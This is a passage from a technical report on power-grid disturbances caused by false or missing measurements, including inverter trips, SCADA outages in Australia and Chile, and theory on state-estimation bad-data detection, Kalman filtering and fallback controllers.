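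NERC recommended that turbine controls not depend on a single sensor and that timers avoid periods close to those at which the grid naturally oscillates. It also suggested that a controller shut the unit down if this kind of alarm persists beyond a short time. That would have ended the Florida oscillation much sooner, but the number of repetitions allowed before shutdown must be chosen carefully. In South Australia, wind turbines reached the limit on a counter and disconnected when the grid most needed them.

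### California: a distorted wave and a 10-millisecond limit

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire burned beneath transmission lines north-east of Los Angeles. At 11:45 it caused a short circuit on a 500,000-volt line, and relays disconnected the line within 42 milliseconds, as they were meant to. The output of solar plants across the region then fell by nearly 1,200 megawatts, although the fault had not cut any of them off from the grid.

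About 700 megawatts of the lost solar output came from inverters that had calculated a frequency below 57 hertz, the threshold below which they were set to disconnect within 10 milliseconds. According to NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017), the grid's frequency never fell below 59.867 hertz. Most of the other affected plants had paused their output because they correctly measured low voltage.

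The false reading came from the way a device works out frequency. It tracks how quickly the voltage wave moves through its cycle, and a short circuit can make the wave jump suddenly. Suppose that the wave jumps back by 20 degrees, or one-eighteenth of a cycle. A device that measures over a single cycle of a 60-hertz grid counts only 17/18 of a cycle in that time, and calculates:

60 × 17/18 = 56.7 hertz

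Over ten cycles, the same jump gives 59.7 hertz. The shorter measurement falls below the 57-hertz limit even though the grid has not slowed down.

The manufacturers tested this explanation by playing recordings of the fault into their inverters. One model calculated a frequency close to its 57-hertz limit, far below the true frequency. Its manufacturer agreed to delay disconnection by five seconds for low frequency and two seconds for high frequency. The wave is distorted only during the fault and for a moment afterwards, so the false reading ends long before the five-second delay does, while a real shortage of power lasts longer.

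Waiting poses little risk to an inverter, because its electronics usually tolerate a wide range of frequencies. The 10-millisecond setting came largely from a misunderstanding. The North American standard listed "instantaneous trip" for 57 hertz and below, and some manufacturers thought this required their inverters to disconnect, when it only allowed them to.

A simple plausibility check would also have caught the error. To drop three hertz during a 42-millisecond fault, the frequency would have had to fall at about 70 hertz per second. That is more than ten times the rate at which South Australia's frequency collapsed six weeks later, and the western grid of North America is far too large for its frequency to change that fast.

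### What came back in later disturbances

After the fire, solar plant owners checked their inverters at NERC's request and reported more than 6,200 megawatts with the same weakness. The maker had corrected over 97% of its transmission-connected inverters in California's main grid area by 9 October 2017, when the Canyon 2 fire caused two more short circuits. According to NERC and WECC's *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018), none of the inverters disconnected because of frequency, which is good evidence that the delay worked.

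The region still lost 682 megawatts of solar output after one fault and 937 megawatts after the other, and voltage readings were now the main problem. Some inverters disconnected because of voltage spikes that lasted less than a quarter of a cycle. The spikes were real, but the inverters compared individual samples with a limit meant for an average over the wave. NERC and WECC recommended filtering the voltage before comparing it with the limit.

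In May 2021 a short circuit near Odessa, Texas, reduced solar output by about 1,100 megawatts. NERC's *Odessa Disturbance Report* (2021) attributes 48 megawatts of the loss to inverters that probably calculated the frequency wrongly. Another 21 megawatts disconnected because a relay had no delay, although its manufacturer advised waiting at least five cycles. NERC's *Odessa Disturbance Webinar* (2021) adds that the relay used a very short measurement window, which the manufacturer was changing. False frequency readings caused about 6% of the loss, compared with well over half in 2016.

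The largest loss in Odessa, 389 megawatts, came from inverters that disconnect when the angle of the voltage jumps by about 10 degrees. Like the relays in 2003, the inverters measured the jump correctly but had a poor rule for interpreting it. One plant that had lost 150 megawatts turned this function off, then lost 133 megawatts in 2022 because another function also responded to jumps in angle, according to ERCOT's *Odessa 2 Update* (2022).

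Firmware updates can also undo corrections to plant settings. CAISO, NERC, and WECC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* (2025) examines four disturbances between March and June 2024, each with a loss of 532 to 1,046 megawatts. Before one of them, an update had restored the old settings at plants whose owners had already improved them, and the plants disconnected again. In 2025, US regulators approved new standards for ride-through, recording disturbances and correcting unexpected behaviour.

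### Sri Lanka: a correct reading and a similar result

Accounts of Sri Lanka's blackout of 9 February 2025, which resembles these incidents, describe a real voltage dip rather than a false reading. A fault at the Panadura substation, south of Colombo, lowered the voltage while solar power was supplying more than half of the country's electricity. According to Newsfirst's *PUCSL Probes February 9 Blackout* (2025), a solar company's director told a public hearing that the low voltage disconnected nearby solar plants and that the resulting fall in frequency disconnected others across the island.

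Ada Derana's *Expert Committee confirms reason for Feb. 9 islandwide blackout* (2025) reports that the national utility emphasised another factor, low inertia, citing an expert committee that gave it as the primary reason. The two explanations are compatible. The Sunday Times' *Other than tripping over monkey business report sheds little light on blackout* reports that all five stages of load shedding operated, but frequency kept falling and the main coal plant tripped.

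If these accounts are right, wider ride-through settings might have prevented the blackout, but better checks on the measurements would not have. In February 2026 the Government of Sri Lanka required electricity distributors to check that rooftop inverters have the correct settings. Asia Clean Energy Forum's *Lessons from Sri Lankas 2025 Blackout* (2026) recommends a central database of inverter types, firmware versions and ride-through capabilities. Such a database could help catch firmware errors like the one in the western United States.

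### Confirming a reading or acting on it at once

The checks that would have helped differ greatly in how long they take.

| Incident | Check that would probably have caught the error | Time the check needs | Time the controller had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2019 | Alarm for unchanged values, or comparison with the state estimator | One to several minutes | Hours |
| Florida, 2019 | Comparison with a separate voltage sensor | Almost none | Very little, if the generator had really lost its load |
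| California, 2016 | Waiting for the fault to end | Roughly a tenth of a second | At least the five seconds its maker later chose |
| California, 2017 | Averaging the voltage over a cycle | About 17 milliseconds | Depends on what the inverter's electronics can withstand |

The controllers in the German and 2016 California incidents had far more time than they needed to confirm the reading, but their designers had not used it. The Florida controller could not safely have waited, because a turbine that has really lost its load speeds up quickly. It needed a separate sensor, which costs money but adds almost no delay.

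Duplicate readings help only if they can fail separately. Suppose a voltage sensor is wrong for one hour in every thousand. If three sensors fail independently, at least two will be wrong together for about three hours in a million. Three devices that share one sensor will all be wrong for one hour in a thousand, over 300 times as often. TenneT and the Florida plant both had this kind of redundancy, which made the fault harder to find in both cases because staff or software took matching readings as confirmation.

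When a controller must stop a fall in frequency, the harm done by waiting depends on the grid. During the second Canyon 2 fault, frequency took 3.3 seconds to fall by 0.12 hertz, so taking a tenth of a second to confirm the measurement would have let it fall about 0.004 hertz further. In South Australia in 2016, the same delay would have let frequency fall another 0.6 hertz, nearly a third of the range in which load shedding had to work. A five-second delay there would be too long for load shedding, but it could still be suitable before an inverter disconnects itself.

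A controller can also do something temporary while it checks. NERC and WECC recommended that an inverter that loses track of the voltage wave keep supplying current at the last angle it measured until it can measure the angle again. Holding the last good value is sensible for the few hundredths of a second that a fault lasts, but it did harm when TenneT's controller did it by accident for 44 hours. A held value therefore needs a time limit, and the controller needs the value's age. A learned controller that receives only the number 723, without its age, cannot directly distinguish a steady flow from a dead link.

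Some faults show up in the results of the controller's own actions. The Florida controller closed the same valves about 270 times without solving the problem. A limit on repetition could have caught this, even if nobody knew which sensor was bad. In Germany, the controller was cutting generation while frequency stayed low for almost two days. Cutting generation at low frequency can be correct for an area with a real surplus, so this pattern would justify an investigation but not an automatic shutdown.

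### Bad readings that leave no report

These incidents are a biased sample, because investigators write reports about bad readings that cause visible harm. When a controller rejects a frozen value and switches to a good backup, the only record is, at most, a log entry. The incidents therefore cannot show how often measurements fail, how often existing checks succeed, or how often a check wrongly rejects a good reading.

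Even harmful readings can go unnoticed. California's grid operator looks for solar and wind failures when total generation drops by more than 500 megawatts after a transmission fault, so it may miss smaller losses. SCADA can also miss brief losses. In Texas, most plant owners did not know that their equipment had behaved abnormally until investigators asked them for data. The Florida plant had been recording odd spikes in its power output every few weeks since August 2018, five months before the oscillation, but they were so infrequent that they looked like a brief loss of signal.

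## What theory says about detecting bad measurements and acting without them

Mathematical analysis can identify which bad readings are bound to go unnoticed, although we can't learn from incident reports how many do. It can also establish limits on how long a controller can rely on predictions and how late it can switch to a simpler method. These results are exact for the models used to derive them, but real grids violate several of the models' assumptions.

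### Checking readings against one another

A state estimator can check its data because a grid usually has more readings than unknowns. The unknowns, x, are the size and angle of the voltage at each node, a point where lines meet. A model h predicts from them what each meter should read:

z = h(x) + error

The estimator chooses the x that minimises

J = sum of (z − h(x))² / σ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of each meter's error, so more accurate meters get more weight. This method is called weighted least squares, and the difference z − h(x) at each meter is that meter's residual. According to Kekatos's *Power System State Estimation*, grids typically have 1.7 to 2.3 readings for each unknown.

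The chi-square test checks whether J is larger than chance would explain. *State Estimation* (Overbye, 2019) explains that with m readings and n unknowns, J should average m − n, with a standard deviation of √(2(m − n)). This assumes that the errors are independent, normally distributed and unbiased. If J is too large, the largest normalised residual test is used to find the bad reading. It divides each residual by the standard deviation that residual would have if every meter were working properly. If the largest result exceeds a threshold, the estimator removes the corresponding reading and runs again.

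Suppose three identical lines join nodes A, B and C in a triangle. A power plant at A supplies 50 megawatts to customers at B and 200 to customers at C. In the simplified model that engineers use for quick calculations, the flow from A to C equals the flow from A to B plus the flow from B to C, so two flows determine all the others. Four meters measure the flows on the three lines and the total leaving A, each with an error standard deviation of 10 megawatts. Suppose also that the meter on line AC reads 60 megawatts too high and the others are exactly right.

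| Meter | True flow | Reading | First estimate | Residual | Normalised residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| BC | 50 | 50 | 70 | −20 | 3.5 |
| AC | 150 | 210 | 170 | 40 | 4.9 |
| Total leaving A | 250 | 250 | 270 | −20 | 3.5 |

J = (0² + 20² + 40² + 20²)/10² = 24. With two surplus readings, J would exceed 6 by chance only 5% of the time, so the chi-square test detects a problem. The AC reading has the largest normalised residual, which exceeds a threshold of 3. After removing that reading, the estimator finds the true flows.

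The first estimate was also wrong about BC, because least squares spreads one meter's error over its neighbours. Kekatos describes an alternative that minimises the sum of the absolute residuals, which in this example would have given the true flows at the first attempt. Larger errors are even easier to catch. In the three-node example in JuliaGrid's *Bad Data Analysis*, one power reading contradicts another at the same node. J is about 70,000, against a limit of 10, and the bad reading's normalised residual is 261.

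### Losing the meters that make the check possible

If the meter for the total leaving A fails, three readings remain for two unknowns. The readings for AB and BC add up to 150, but AC reads 210. The estimator divides the difference equally among the three readings, and all three normalised residuals are 3.5. J is 12, above the 5% limit of 3.8, so the estimator can still detect an error, but it can no longer identify which meter is wrong because the residuals are equal.

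If the BC meter then fails too, the estimator has only two readings, 100 for AB and 210 for AC. It calculates a flow of 110 on BC, more than twice the true figure, and every residual is zero. The AC reading has become a critical measurement, meaning that the grid would be unobservable without it. The residual of a critical measurement is always zero, no matter how large its error is.

As the meters failed, J fell from 24 to 12 to 0, so the fit improved while the estimate of BC got worse. A controller that uses J to measure data quality would rate its data as better while losing the ability to check any of it, so it also needs to track how many surplus readings each part of the grid has left.

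A single bad reading is harder to detect from J in a larger grid. Overbye reports that MISO's model had 54,433 nodes in 2015, which means about 109,000 unknowns. If MISO had twice as many readings as unknowns, J would average about 109,000, with a standard deviation of about 470. The error on line AC would add only 24, too little to stand out from the normal variation. The normalised residual test doesn't have this problem, but about 590 healthy readings would exceed a threshold of 3 by chance, and about 14 would exceed 4.

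### Errors that agree with one another

Both tests work best when errors are unrelated. The next table returns to the four meters and a threshold of 3.

| What is wrong | Readings for AB, BC, AC and total | What the tests do | Final estimate for BC | True flow on BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC and AC both read 60 too high | 100, 110, 210, 250 | Remove the total, which is correct | 110 | 50 |
| BC, AC and the total all read 60 too high | 100, 110, 210, 310 | Detect nothing | 110 | 50 |
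| Line BC is out, but the model has it in service | 50, 0, 200, 250 | Remove BC, which is correct | 150 | 0 |

In the first case, two wrong readings agree with each other, so the correct one appears to be the bad one. A fault shared by two meters at C could cause this.

In the last case, all four meters are right but the map is wrong, so the model requires the flow on AC to equal the sum of the other two. The estimator removes the correct reading of zero, and the remaining three then fit perfectly with a flow of 150 megawatts on a line that is out of service. Kekatos notes that an estimator can easily detect an error in the map but can hardly identify it. In 2003, a wrong line status left MISO's estimator without a solution. Its staff could see that failure, but a wrong solution that fit the readings would have been harder to notice.

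The second case illustrates a general limit, which Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved for the simplified model. In that model, the readings are z = Hx + error, where H is a fixed table of numbers. Suppose that the combined errors equal Hc, meaning exactly the change in readings that a real change c in the grid would cause. The estimate then moves by c, and the residuals become

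(z + Hc) − H(x + c) = z − Hx

They are the same as before. Liu and colleagues were studying deliberate tampering, but the algebra does not depend on what caused the errors.

An ordinary failure can produce the same result. If every reading freezes at the same moment, the readings keep describing the grid as it was then. The residuals stay as small as they were at that moment, however much the grid changes, so both tests accept the data indefinitely.

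*Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) extends the limit to the full alternating-current equations. It treats all physically possible sets of readings as a curved surface and J as the squared distance from that surface, so an error that moves the readings along the surface doesn't change J. The limit also applies to learned detectors that compress a set of readings and measure how well they can reconstruct it, because they also measure distance from that surface.

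A larger surplus of readings doesn't remove the limit either. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) uses a test grid with about 2.7 readings per unknown, more than Kekatos's typical range, and still finds that no residual test can detect a consistent false state from a single snapshot. It therefore adds a test that compares the estimated state with states seen in normal operation. An alarm for unchanged values, like those European operators adopted after 2019, would still detect a complete freeze.

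Comparing measurements with normal operation has a serious drawback, because correct readings can also look wrong when the grid is in trouble. A detector trained on European records from before 2025 might have rejected correct readings from Spain in the final minute before the 2025 blackout.

Fast events also disturb the residual tests. Overbye lists SCADA's staggered polling among the causes of bad data. When plants trip within seconds of one another, some readings date from before a trip and some from after it, so readings from working meters are inconsistent. A controller that always attributes a large J to broken sensors would discard good data during an emergency.

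### How often readings have to arrive

When readings are missing rather than false, a controller can fill the gaps with predictions. The standard tool is the Kalman filter, which predicts the system's next state from a model and corrects the prediction when a reading arrives. If no reading arrives, the filter keeps its prediction. The Kalman filter is one kind of observer, which is software that runs a model alongside the real system and uses readings to keep the model's state close to the system's.

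Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, asked how many readings such a filter can lose. The simplest case has a single quantity:

x(k+1) = a·x(k) + noise

If a is larger than 1 in size, any deviation grows by itself. Each missed reading then multiplies the filter's average squared error by a² and adds some fresh noise. If readings arrive with probability p, a miss has probability 1 − p, so the error stays bounded on average only if (1 − p)·a² is less than 1. That gives the threshold:

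p > 1 − 1/a²

For a = 1.25, a² is 1.5625 and the threshold is 0.36, so more than 36% of readings must arrive. The error grows steeply as the arrival rate falls towards 36%. If each step adds noise with a variance of 1, the average squared error is at least 1.2 when 90% of readings arrive, 4.6 at 50%, 16 at 40% and 64 at 37%. When Sinopoli and colleagues simulated arrival rates on either side of the threshold, a small increase in the rate reduced the error about a thousandfold.

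The value of a depends on how fast the deviation grows and how often the meter reports. If the deviation doubles every ten seconds and a reading is sent every four seconds, a is 1.32 and at least 43% of the readings must arrive. If the deviation doubles every second, a is 16 and the threshold rises to 99.6%. With a PMU sending 50 readings a second, fewer than 3% would need to arrive to follow that same deviation. A controller that receives frequent readings can therefore tolerate losing a far larger share of them, provided the losses are scattered.

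No threshold applies when deviations die away on their own, as they do on a healthy grid. With a = 0.9 and the same noise, once any initial error has faded, the average squared error stays below about 5.3 even if no more readings arrive. A controller that performs well without telemetry on calm days can therefore still fail when the grid becomes unstable, so tests on calm days are weak evidence of how it will perform on an unstable grid.

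Later work showed that the threshold depends on how one measures error. *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (2009) proves that the average size of the error, without squaring, stays bounded when the arrival rate is above 1 − 1/|a|, or 20% for a = 1.25. Kar, Sinopoli and Moura (2009), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, found that the filter's uncertainty can settle into a steady distribution at any arrival rate above zero. Below the threshold for squared error, that distribution has no finite average, because occasional long gaps between measurements produce enormous errors. Squared error is the better measure for a grid operator, since one enormous error can cause a blackout. For larger systems, the original paper gave only bounds on the threshold, but *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*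 (2010) calculates it for a very general class of these systems.

The weakest assumption for a grid is that each reading is lost independently. Sinopoli and colleagues acknowledge that real losses are often related to one another and to the state of the system. A storm can bring down a power line and a communications link together. If TenneT had lost no other readings in 2019, its 44-hour freeze would have left an arrival rate of 99.5% for the year, with all the losses in one block. Errors compound over consecutive losses, so with a = 1.25, an initial error grows about ninefold over ten missed readings and about 7,500-fold over 40.

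The filter also needs missing readings to be flagged. Without a flag, it would have treated TenneT's frozen values as new readings and corrected its predictions towards them, which is worse than receiving no readings.

### Holding the last command or sending zero

Commands can also get lost on their way to the equipment. *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?* (Schenato, 2009) compares the two simplest responses. The equipment can hold the last command it received or apply zero, meaning no correction, until a new one arrives. In the paper, the controller always knows the true state, so the analysis covers only lost commands.

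He scored each method by adding up the squared deviations and the squared commands, with a weight on the commands. The system was again a single quantity that grows by itself, with a = 1.2. Neither method can stabilise it if the share of lost commands reaches 1/a², or 69%. Below that limit, the better method varies. The table gives total scores from his equations, and lower is better. In the "costly" columns, commands carry ten times the weight of deviations.

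| Commands lost | Free commands: zero | Free commands: hold | Costly commands: zero | Costly commands: hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 7.8 | 7.4 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 8.2 | 21 | 18 |
| 65% | 16 | 96 | 86 | 148 |

If the control objective does not penalize large commands, the best controller removes a deviation in one step with a large correction. Repeating that correction when the next command is missing causes an overshoot, so applying a zero command is better. If the objective does penalize large commands, the best controller makes small corrections that change slowly. The last command is then close to what the next would have been, so holding it is better until the gaps become long.

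Whether a grid controller holds its last command or sends zero should depend on what the command does. A power plant's output setting changes slowly, so holding it for a few seconds is reasonable. A command that damps an oscillation has to reverse with every half swing. During the five-second oscillation in Iberia, a damping command held for 2.5 seconds would have pushed the wrong way and made the swing larger, so zero is safer for this kind of command.

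In Schenato's equations, "zero" means no correction to the system's normal state, not zero output. He also mentions a third option, in which each message includes a short sequence of future commands for the equipment to use if later messages fail. This avoids repeating an outdated command, but the sequence is only as good as the predictions used to create it.

### Keeping a simpler controller in reserve

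A fallback can be a second controller instead of a fixed command. In the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, a complex controller runs the system while a simple one stands by. Engineers can prove little about the complex controller, which might be a neural network, but they can prove that the simple one returns the system to safety from any state in a set called the recoverable region. A switching rule checks each command from the complex controller before it takes effect, and switches to the simple controller if the command would take the system out of that region.

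This approach is attractive because nobody has to verify the complex controller. Dai and colleagues similarly argue that if an external checker has to approve a generative AI model's actions, the model only proposes them and a separate system has to decide. They also argue that safety conditions must hold at every moment, not just at the end. The recoverable region is meant to guarantee this.

But the switching rule depends on measurements too. If the complex controller, the simple controller and the switch share a failed sensor, as the three devices in Florida did, the design offers no protection. The simple controller should therefore have its own readings, and the switch should also respond to missing or old data.

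Even good readings contain some error, so the switch needs a safety margin. Suppose that voltage must stay below 435 kilovolts, the sensor may be wrong by 2 kilovolts, and voltage can rise by half a kilovolt a second, as it sometimes did in Spain. The highest reading the controller can accept is then

435 − 2 − (0.5 × age of the reading in seconds)

For a fresh reading this is 433 kilovolts. After 26 seconds it falls to 420, the top of the normal European range, and the controller can no longer be sure that a voltage last measured at 420 is still safe. Engineers can therefore calculate how long a controller may keep using a reading, instead of picking a round number. The calculation is only as reliable as the assumed rate of voltage rise, which was too low for the final seconds before the Iberian blackout.

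### Why low inertia brings the switch forward

The same reasoning applies to frequency. Suppose that an area on its own loses 100 megawatts of generation and must stay above 49 hertz. The simple controller replaces the missing power with a battery, which takes half a second, and the frequency reading may be wrong by 0.05 hertz. The controller has to switch before the reading falls below

49 + 0.05 + RoCoF × (0.5 + age of the reading)

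| Stored energy | RoCoF | Lowest safe reading, if fresh | Lowest safe reading, if half a second old | Time from the loss to the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 MWs | 0.25 Hz/s | 49.18 Hz | 49.30 Hz | 3.3 seconds |
| 3,000 MWs | 0.83 Hz/s | 49.47 Hz | 49.88 Hz | 0.6 seconds |
| 1,000 MWs | 2.5 Hz/s | 50.30 Hz | 51.55 Hz | None |

In the last row, the grid would have to switch to the simple controller at a frequency above its normal 50 hertz, so no switching rule can be fast enough. The simple controller must already be controlling the grid when the generator fails, or the grid must run in a way that makes such a loss impossible.

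In the middle row, the reading is half a second old, so the controller must switch when it sees 49.88 hertz. Ordinary schedule changes in Europe have caused dips about that deep, so a controller with the same rule there would often switch when nothing was wrong. Each unnecessary switch would do some harm. Fresher readings make false switches less common. Like South Australia's protection scheme, the controller also needs an up-to-date figure for inertia.

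### Controllers that retune themselves

A controller can also keep running in a reduced form. Dehghani, Khan and Nazaripouya (2026), in *Human-on-the-loop Resilient Control of Inverter-Based Resources Under Actuator Degradation*, describe one for inverters that have lost some of their capacity. It sets a limit below the inverter's physical maximum and cuts back any command above that limit:

command = (wanted + μ × limit) / (1 + μ)

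For an inverter that can supply 100 megavars but has a limit of 80, a controller request for 110 becomes a command of 95 when μ = 1 and 86 when μ = 4. A higher μ keeps more capacity for the next disturbance but lets voltage stray further from its target. The controller also changes the target so that it doesn't keep retuning to reach a voltage the damaged inverter can't achieve. In simulations of an inverter that lost capacity in stages, the design regulated voltage better than conventional methods.

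The design assumes that an operator estimates the damage and chooses μ, which is practical for slow voltage problems but not when frequency falls within seconds. It is also designed for impaired equipment, not bad readings. The controller adjusts its settings in proportion to the gap between measured and target voltage. If the measurement froze at a value away from the target, the gap would remain whatever the controller did, and the controller would keep adjusting its settings to correct an error that might not exist. It should therefore stop retuning when the data are in doubt.

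Dehghani and colleagues cite other designs that address bad data, including an observer for load-frequency control when measurements arrive late or sporadically. They object that these methods handle only the faults their designers modelled. The criticism is fair, but an operator who sees the same bad data may do no better.

Frost and Nieße (2026), in *Architectures for Robust Self-Organizing Energy Systems under Information and Control Constraints*, use "observer" differently, to mean software that watches other controllers. They simulated a neighbourhood in which software agents exchange messages to manage wind turbines, solar panels, batteries and households, and one agent sends false power values. An observer could not reliably detect the false values from message times, delays and traffic volume alone; it had to read the values themselves. A separate observer for each agent worked better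 than a single central one, probably because each could learn one agent's normal behaviour.

In this design, a second program then excludes the faulty agent. A central program can pass the agent's task to another agent, but a local program often lacks the information to do so. In the test with a central program, the agents took no longer than normal to reach a solution while the false values were circulating, so monitoring the system's speed would not have revealed the problem.

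### When no safe state is left

The Simplex design assumes that a recoverable region exists and that the system is still inside it. An aircraft can usually return to level flight, but a grid's recoverable region changes with its load, its reserves and the lines in service. Engineers have to calculate the region from a model, so a wrong map of the grid or an unknown plant setting, like the ride-through limits in South Australia, can make the region look larger than it is.

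The region can also disappear within a second. In AEMO's simulations of the 2016 blackout, disconnecting customers before the Heywood interconnector tripped could save most of South Australia's supply, but disconnecting them afterwards could not. Even a perfectly verified fallback would not have helped if it had begun to act half a second too late. For a grid like that, part of the fallback has to be in place beforehand, as the state's import limits are.

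## Fallback rules in control rooms and equipment now in service

The fallbacks in service today are mostly simpler than the ones theorists study. When a control room loses its data, its operators telephone other companies. When a solar inverter loses its communication link, it drops to a fixed power limit. How well these rules work depends largely on what else fails at the same time.

### What North American control rooms must do

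Since 2018, the NERC standard TOP-010 has required transmission operators to have a monitor that alerts staff when the alarm program fails, as one did unnoticed in Ohio in 2003. They must also have a procedure for judging the quality of real-time data and handling bad data. Under another standard, BAL-005, staff who supervise load-frequency control must be able to see flags on missing or invalid inputs.

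Other standards set time limits. TOP-001 requires an assessment of the grid at least every 30 minutes. EOP-008, in the version that NERC (2017) submitted for approval, gives a company up to two hours to make its backup control capability fully operational.

These are rules for informing people and giving them time to act. Each company still decides what an automatic controller does with a flagged value. The rules also depend on bad values being flagged, but TenneT's frozen readings in 2019 looked valid.

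NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) counts 42 reported failures of energy management systems in 2024, up from 33 in 2023, although the five-year trend was downward. In 27 of the 42, a control room completely lost the ability to monitor or control its grid. Another ten involved the state estimator or contingency analysis, and errors in companies' models of neighbouring grids were the main cause. None of the 42 cut off customers or disconnected a power plant or line.

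Software was the largest cause of failures between 2020 and 2024. In some of the total losses of monitoring and control in 2024, the servers were at one control centre and the operators at another, and the connection between them failed, once because a software licence had expired. In another 2024 case, a company lost all monitoring and control after it replaced a broken satellite clock and configured the new time source incorrectly.

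The average outage from 2020 to 2024 lasted 77 minutes, and NERC calculates that the systems were available 99.992% of the time, or all but about 42 minutes a year. Random outages would rarely coincide with an emergency, but an emergency can itself cause an outage, as happened in Chile.

### Australia's 55 minutes without data

On 24 January 2021 AEMO lost its SCADA system. AEMO's *Final Report* (2021) traces the failure to 13:44, when an operator silenced a repeating alarm twice within about 25 seconds, which was normal practice. A software bug corrupted the copy of this action on the standby servers, and the alarm programs crashed. AEMO had two servers at each of its two control sites, and the copying that kept all four identical spread the fault to all of them. FirstEnergy's backup server had failed in much the same way in 2003.

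Several warning signs preceded the full failure. Almost two hours before it, at 13:47, the system recorded a 15.7-second delay in its data, but the delay did not set off an alarm. Snowy Hydro, a generating company, had been receiving late control signals since about 13:56 and reported them at 15:17. The software's supplier, GE, had recommended a patch three days before the failure. AEMO planned to install it in March because nobody yet knew that the bug could bring down the live servers.

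By 15:46 the data were failing everywhere, and AEMO could not switch to its other site, which had the same problem. Staff asked generators to leave load-frequency control and follow the market's targets by hand. They asked the transmission companies, whose own SCADA still worked, to watch the grid and report anything unusual. AEMO could still see the frequency through a backup system.

The software that sets those targets every five minutes kept running, with substitutes for the data it had lost.

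| Missing input | Substitute | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Output of plants that follow market targets | Each plant's previous target | Targets kept coming throughout |
| Other SCADA readings | Last good value, for up to 72 hours | Outdated line ratings |
| Current demand | Past demand and the previous run's supply figures | Moderate deviations in three states |
| Output of 63 wind and solar sites | Forecasts from weather data alone | Less accurate, by an unknown amount |
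| Output of 11 other renewable sites | Last target received | Targets stopped changing |

Two rules that protect a line in central Queensland use a rating sent by telemetry, and both kept using the last value received when the data stopped arriving. The rules restricted several power plants, and the price in Queensland rose to $15,000 per megawatt-hour. Generators then cut their offer prices to sell more power, and the price fell to almost −$1,000. AEMO considers it likely that the missing data affected both rules.

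An outdated rating can also be too high. Lines can carry less power in hot weather, so on a warming day a rating held since dawn could allow an overload. The 72-hour limit gives little protection, since TenneT's readings were frozen for only 44 hours. A line rating, a plant's output and a region's demand change at different speeds, so each needs its own time limit.

The grid itself stayed secure, with frequency between 49.9 and about 50.16 hertz, largely because large generators adjusted their output to the frequency they measured themselves. Australia had made this response mandatory in 2020, and by January 2021 about 29,000 megawatts of capacity provided it at least in part. As frequency rose after 16:20, these generators reduced their output to as much as 1,157 megawatts below their targets. Following the targets exactly would have pushed the frequency higher.

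This is good evidence for local control as a fallback, though only on a fairly calm afternoon. The event also exposed a weakness in the rules for suspending the market. One criterion was the gap between targets and actual conditions, which exceeded its limit in some intervals because the generators were correctly responding to frequency. AEMO did not suspend the market, because other criteria also had to be met, and it later simplified the criteria. A supervisor that assessed a learned controller only by how closely it followed central targets could likewise treat a correct response to frequency as a failure.

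At 16:45, just as the data returned, the transmission company ElectraNet told AEMO that a bushfire had tripped several lines in South Australia. AEMO reports that the event disconnected 75 megawatts of generation and reduced demand by about 250 megawatts. If it had happened half an hour earlier, AEMO would have had to manage it by telephone.

### Identical backups and wrong inputs

Three weeks later AusNet, which owns most of Victoria's transmission network, lost its SCADA as well. One server failed at 04:59 because its solid-state drive stopped working, and the others took over. By 07:00 they had all failed in the same way. The drives had a firmware fault that appeared after a certain number of hours in use, so servers that had started at the same time failed at about the same time. AusNet sent staff to important substations to read the alarms on site, and it restored the system at 08:07.

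The failure also stopped the controls for Murraylink, a direct-current link between Victoria and South Australia. The link had been carrying 185 megawatts and cut its flow to zero at 07:03, which AEMO describes as the expected response. Zero is a safe setting because a link carrying no power cannot overload the lines around it, but the grids at each end have to make up the difference. They were able to do so that morning, though the same default could worsen a shortage in South Australia.

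Such failures have continued. WattClarity's *AEMO incident report released, on Frequency Spike due to Self-Forecast Vendor glitch* describes an AEMO review of 18 incidents involving SCADA failures in just under three years. In April 2023 network equipment failed at both of AusNet's data centres, and Victoria again lost all its transmission SCADA. This time AEMO suspended the market, according to its *Final Report* (2024). It also suspended the New South Wales market on 23 March 2026, after what WattClarity calls a SCADA-related issue interrupted normal dispatch and pricing.

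Wrong data need a different rule from missing data. Australia's market rules include an automatic check for "manifestly incorrect" inputs. On 17 June 2021 it flagged ten consecutive five-minute intervals, and AEMO's *Report on Manifestly Incorrect Input that affected dispatch* (2021) confirms that four of them contained wrong SCADA values. AEMO then replaced the prices, but it could not retroactively change the dispatch targets that power plants had already received.

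### Chile: a failed return to normal, then a failed backup

Chile's blackout of 25 February 2025 began on a 500,000-volt line whose two circuits were carrying about 1,800 megawatts from north to south. Each circuit had two sets of relays that compare the current at the line's two ends over a communications link. When a communications module failed, the comparison function in the first set became inactive, but the fallback worked, and the second set kept protecting the line through a backup link.

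According to the official failure study, *Estudio para análisis de falla EAF 089/2025* (2025), the first set's link was being restored when the relays, while resynchronising, tripped both circuits even though there was no fault on the line. The line's owner could not yet explain why. A weaker parallel route failed within about two seconds, and the country split into two grids. The southern one collapsed in about five seconds and the northern one after about four minutes, cutting off 11,066 megawatts of demand.

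The relays went back into service on a live line with their trip signals active. Blocking those signals until staff had confirmed that both ends agreed would have been safer, and it was possible because the second set of relays was working. A controller returning from fallback faces the same risk, so it could calculate commands without sending them until its readings and its model of the grid match current conditions.

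The blackout then disabled some of the control systems needed to restore power. Transelec, a large transmission company, housed its main SCADA system and a backup in one building near Santiago. When the building lost grid power at 15:16, the batteries could not keep the system running and the emergency generator did not start automatically. Transelec (2025) explains that staff started the generator by hand, which restored part of the supply at 15:20. They also tried to start the system at a second control centre, but its software did not restart properly, and they had to call the manufacturer in the United States. Transelec's SCADA reconnected to the national coordinator at 17:39, two hours and 23 minutes after the building lost grid power.

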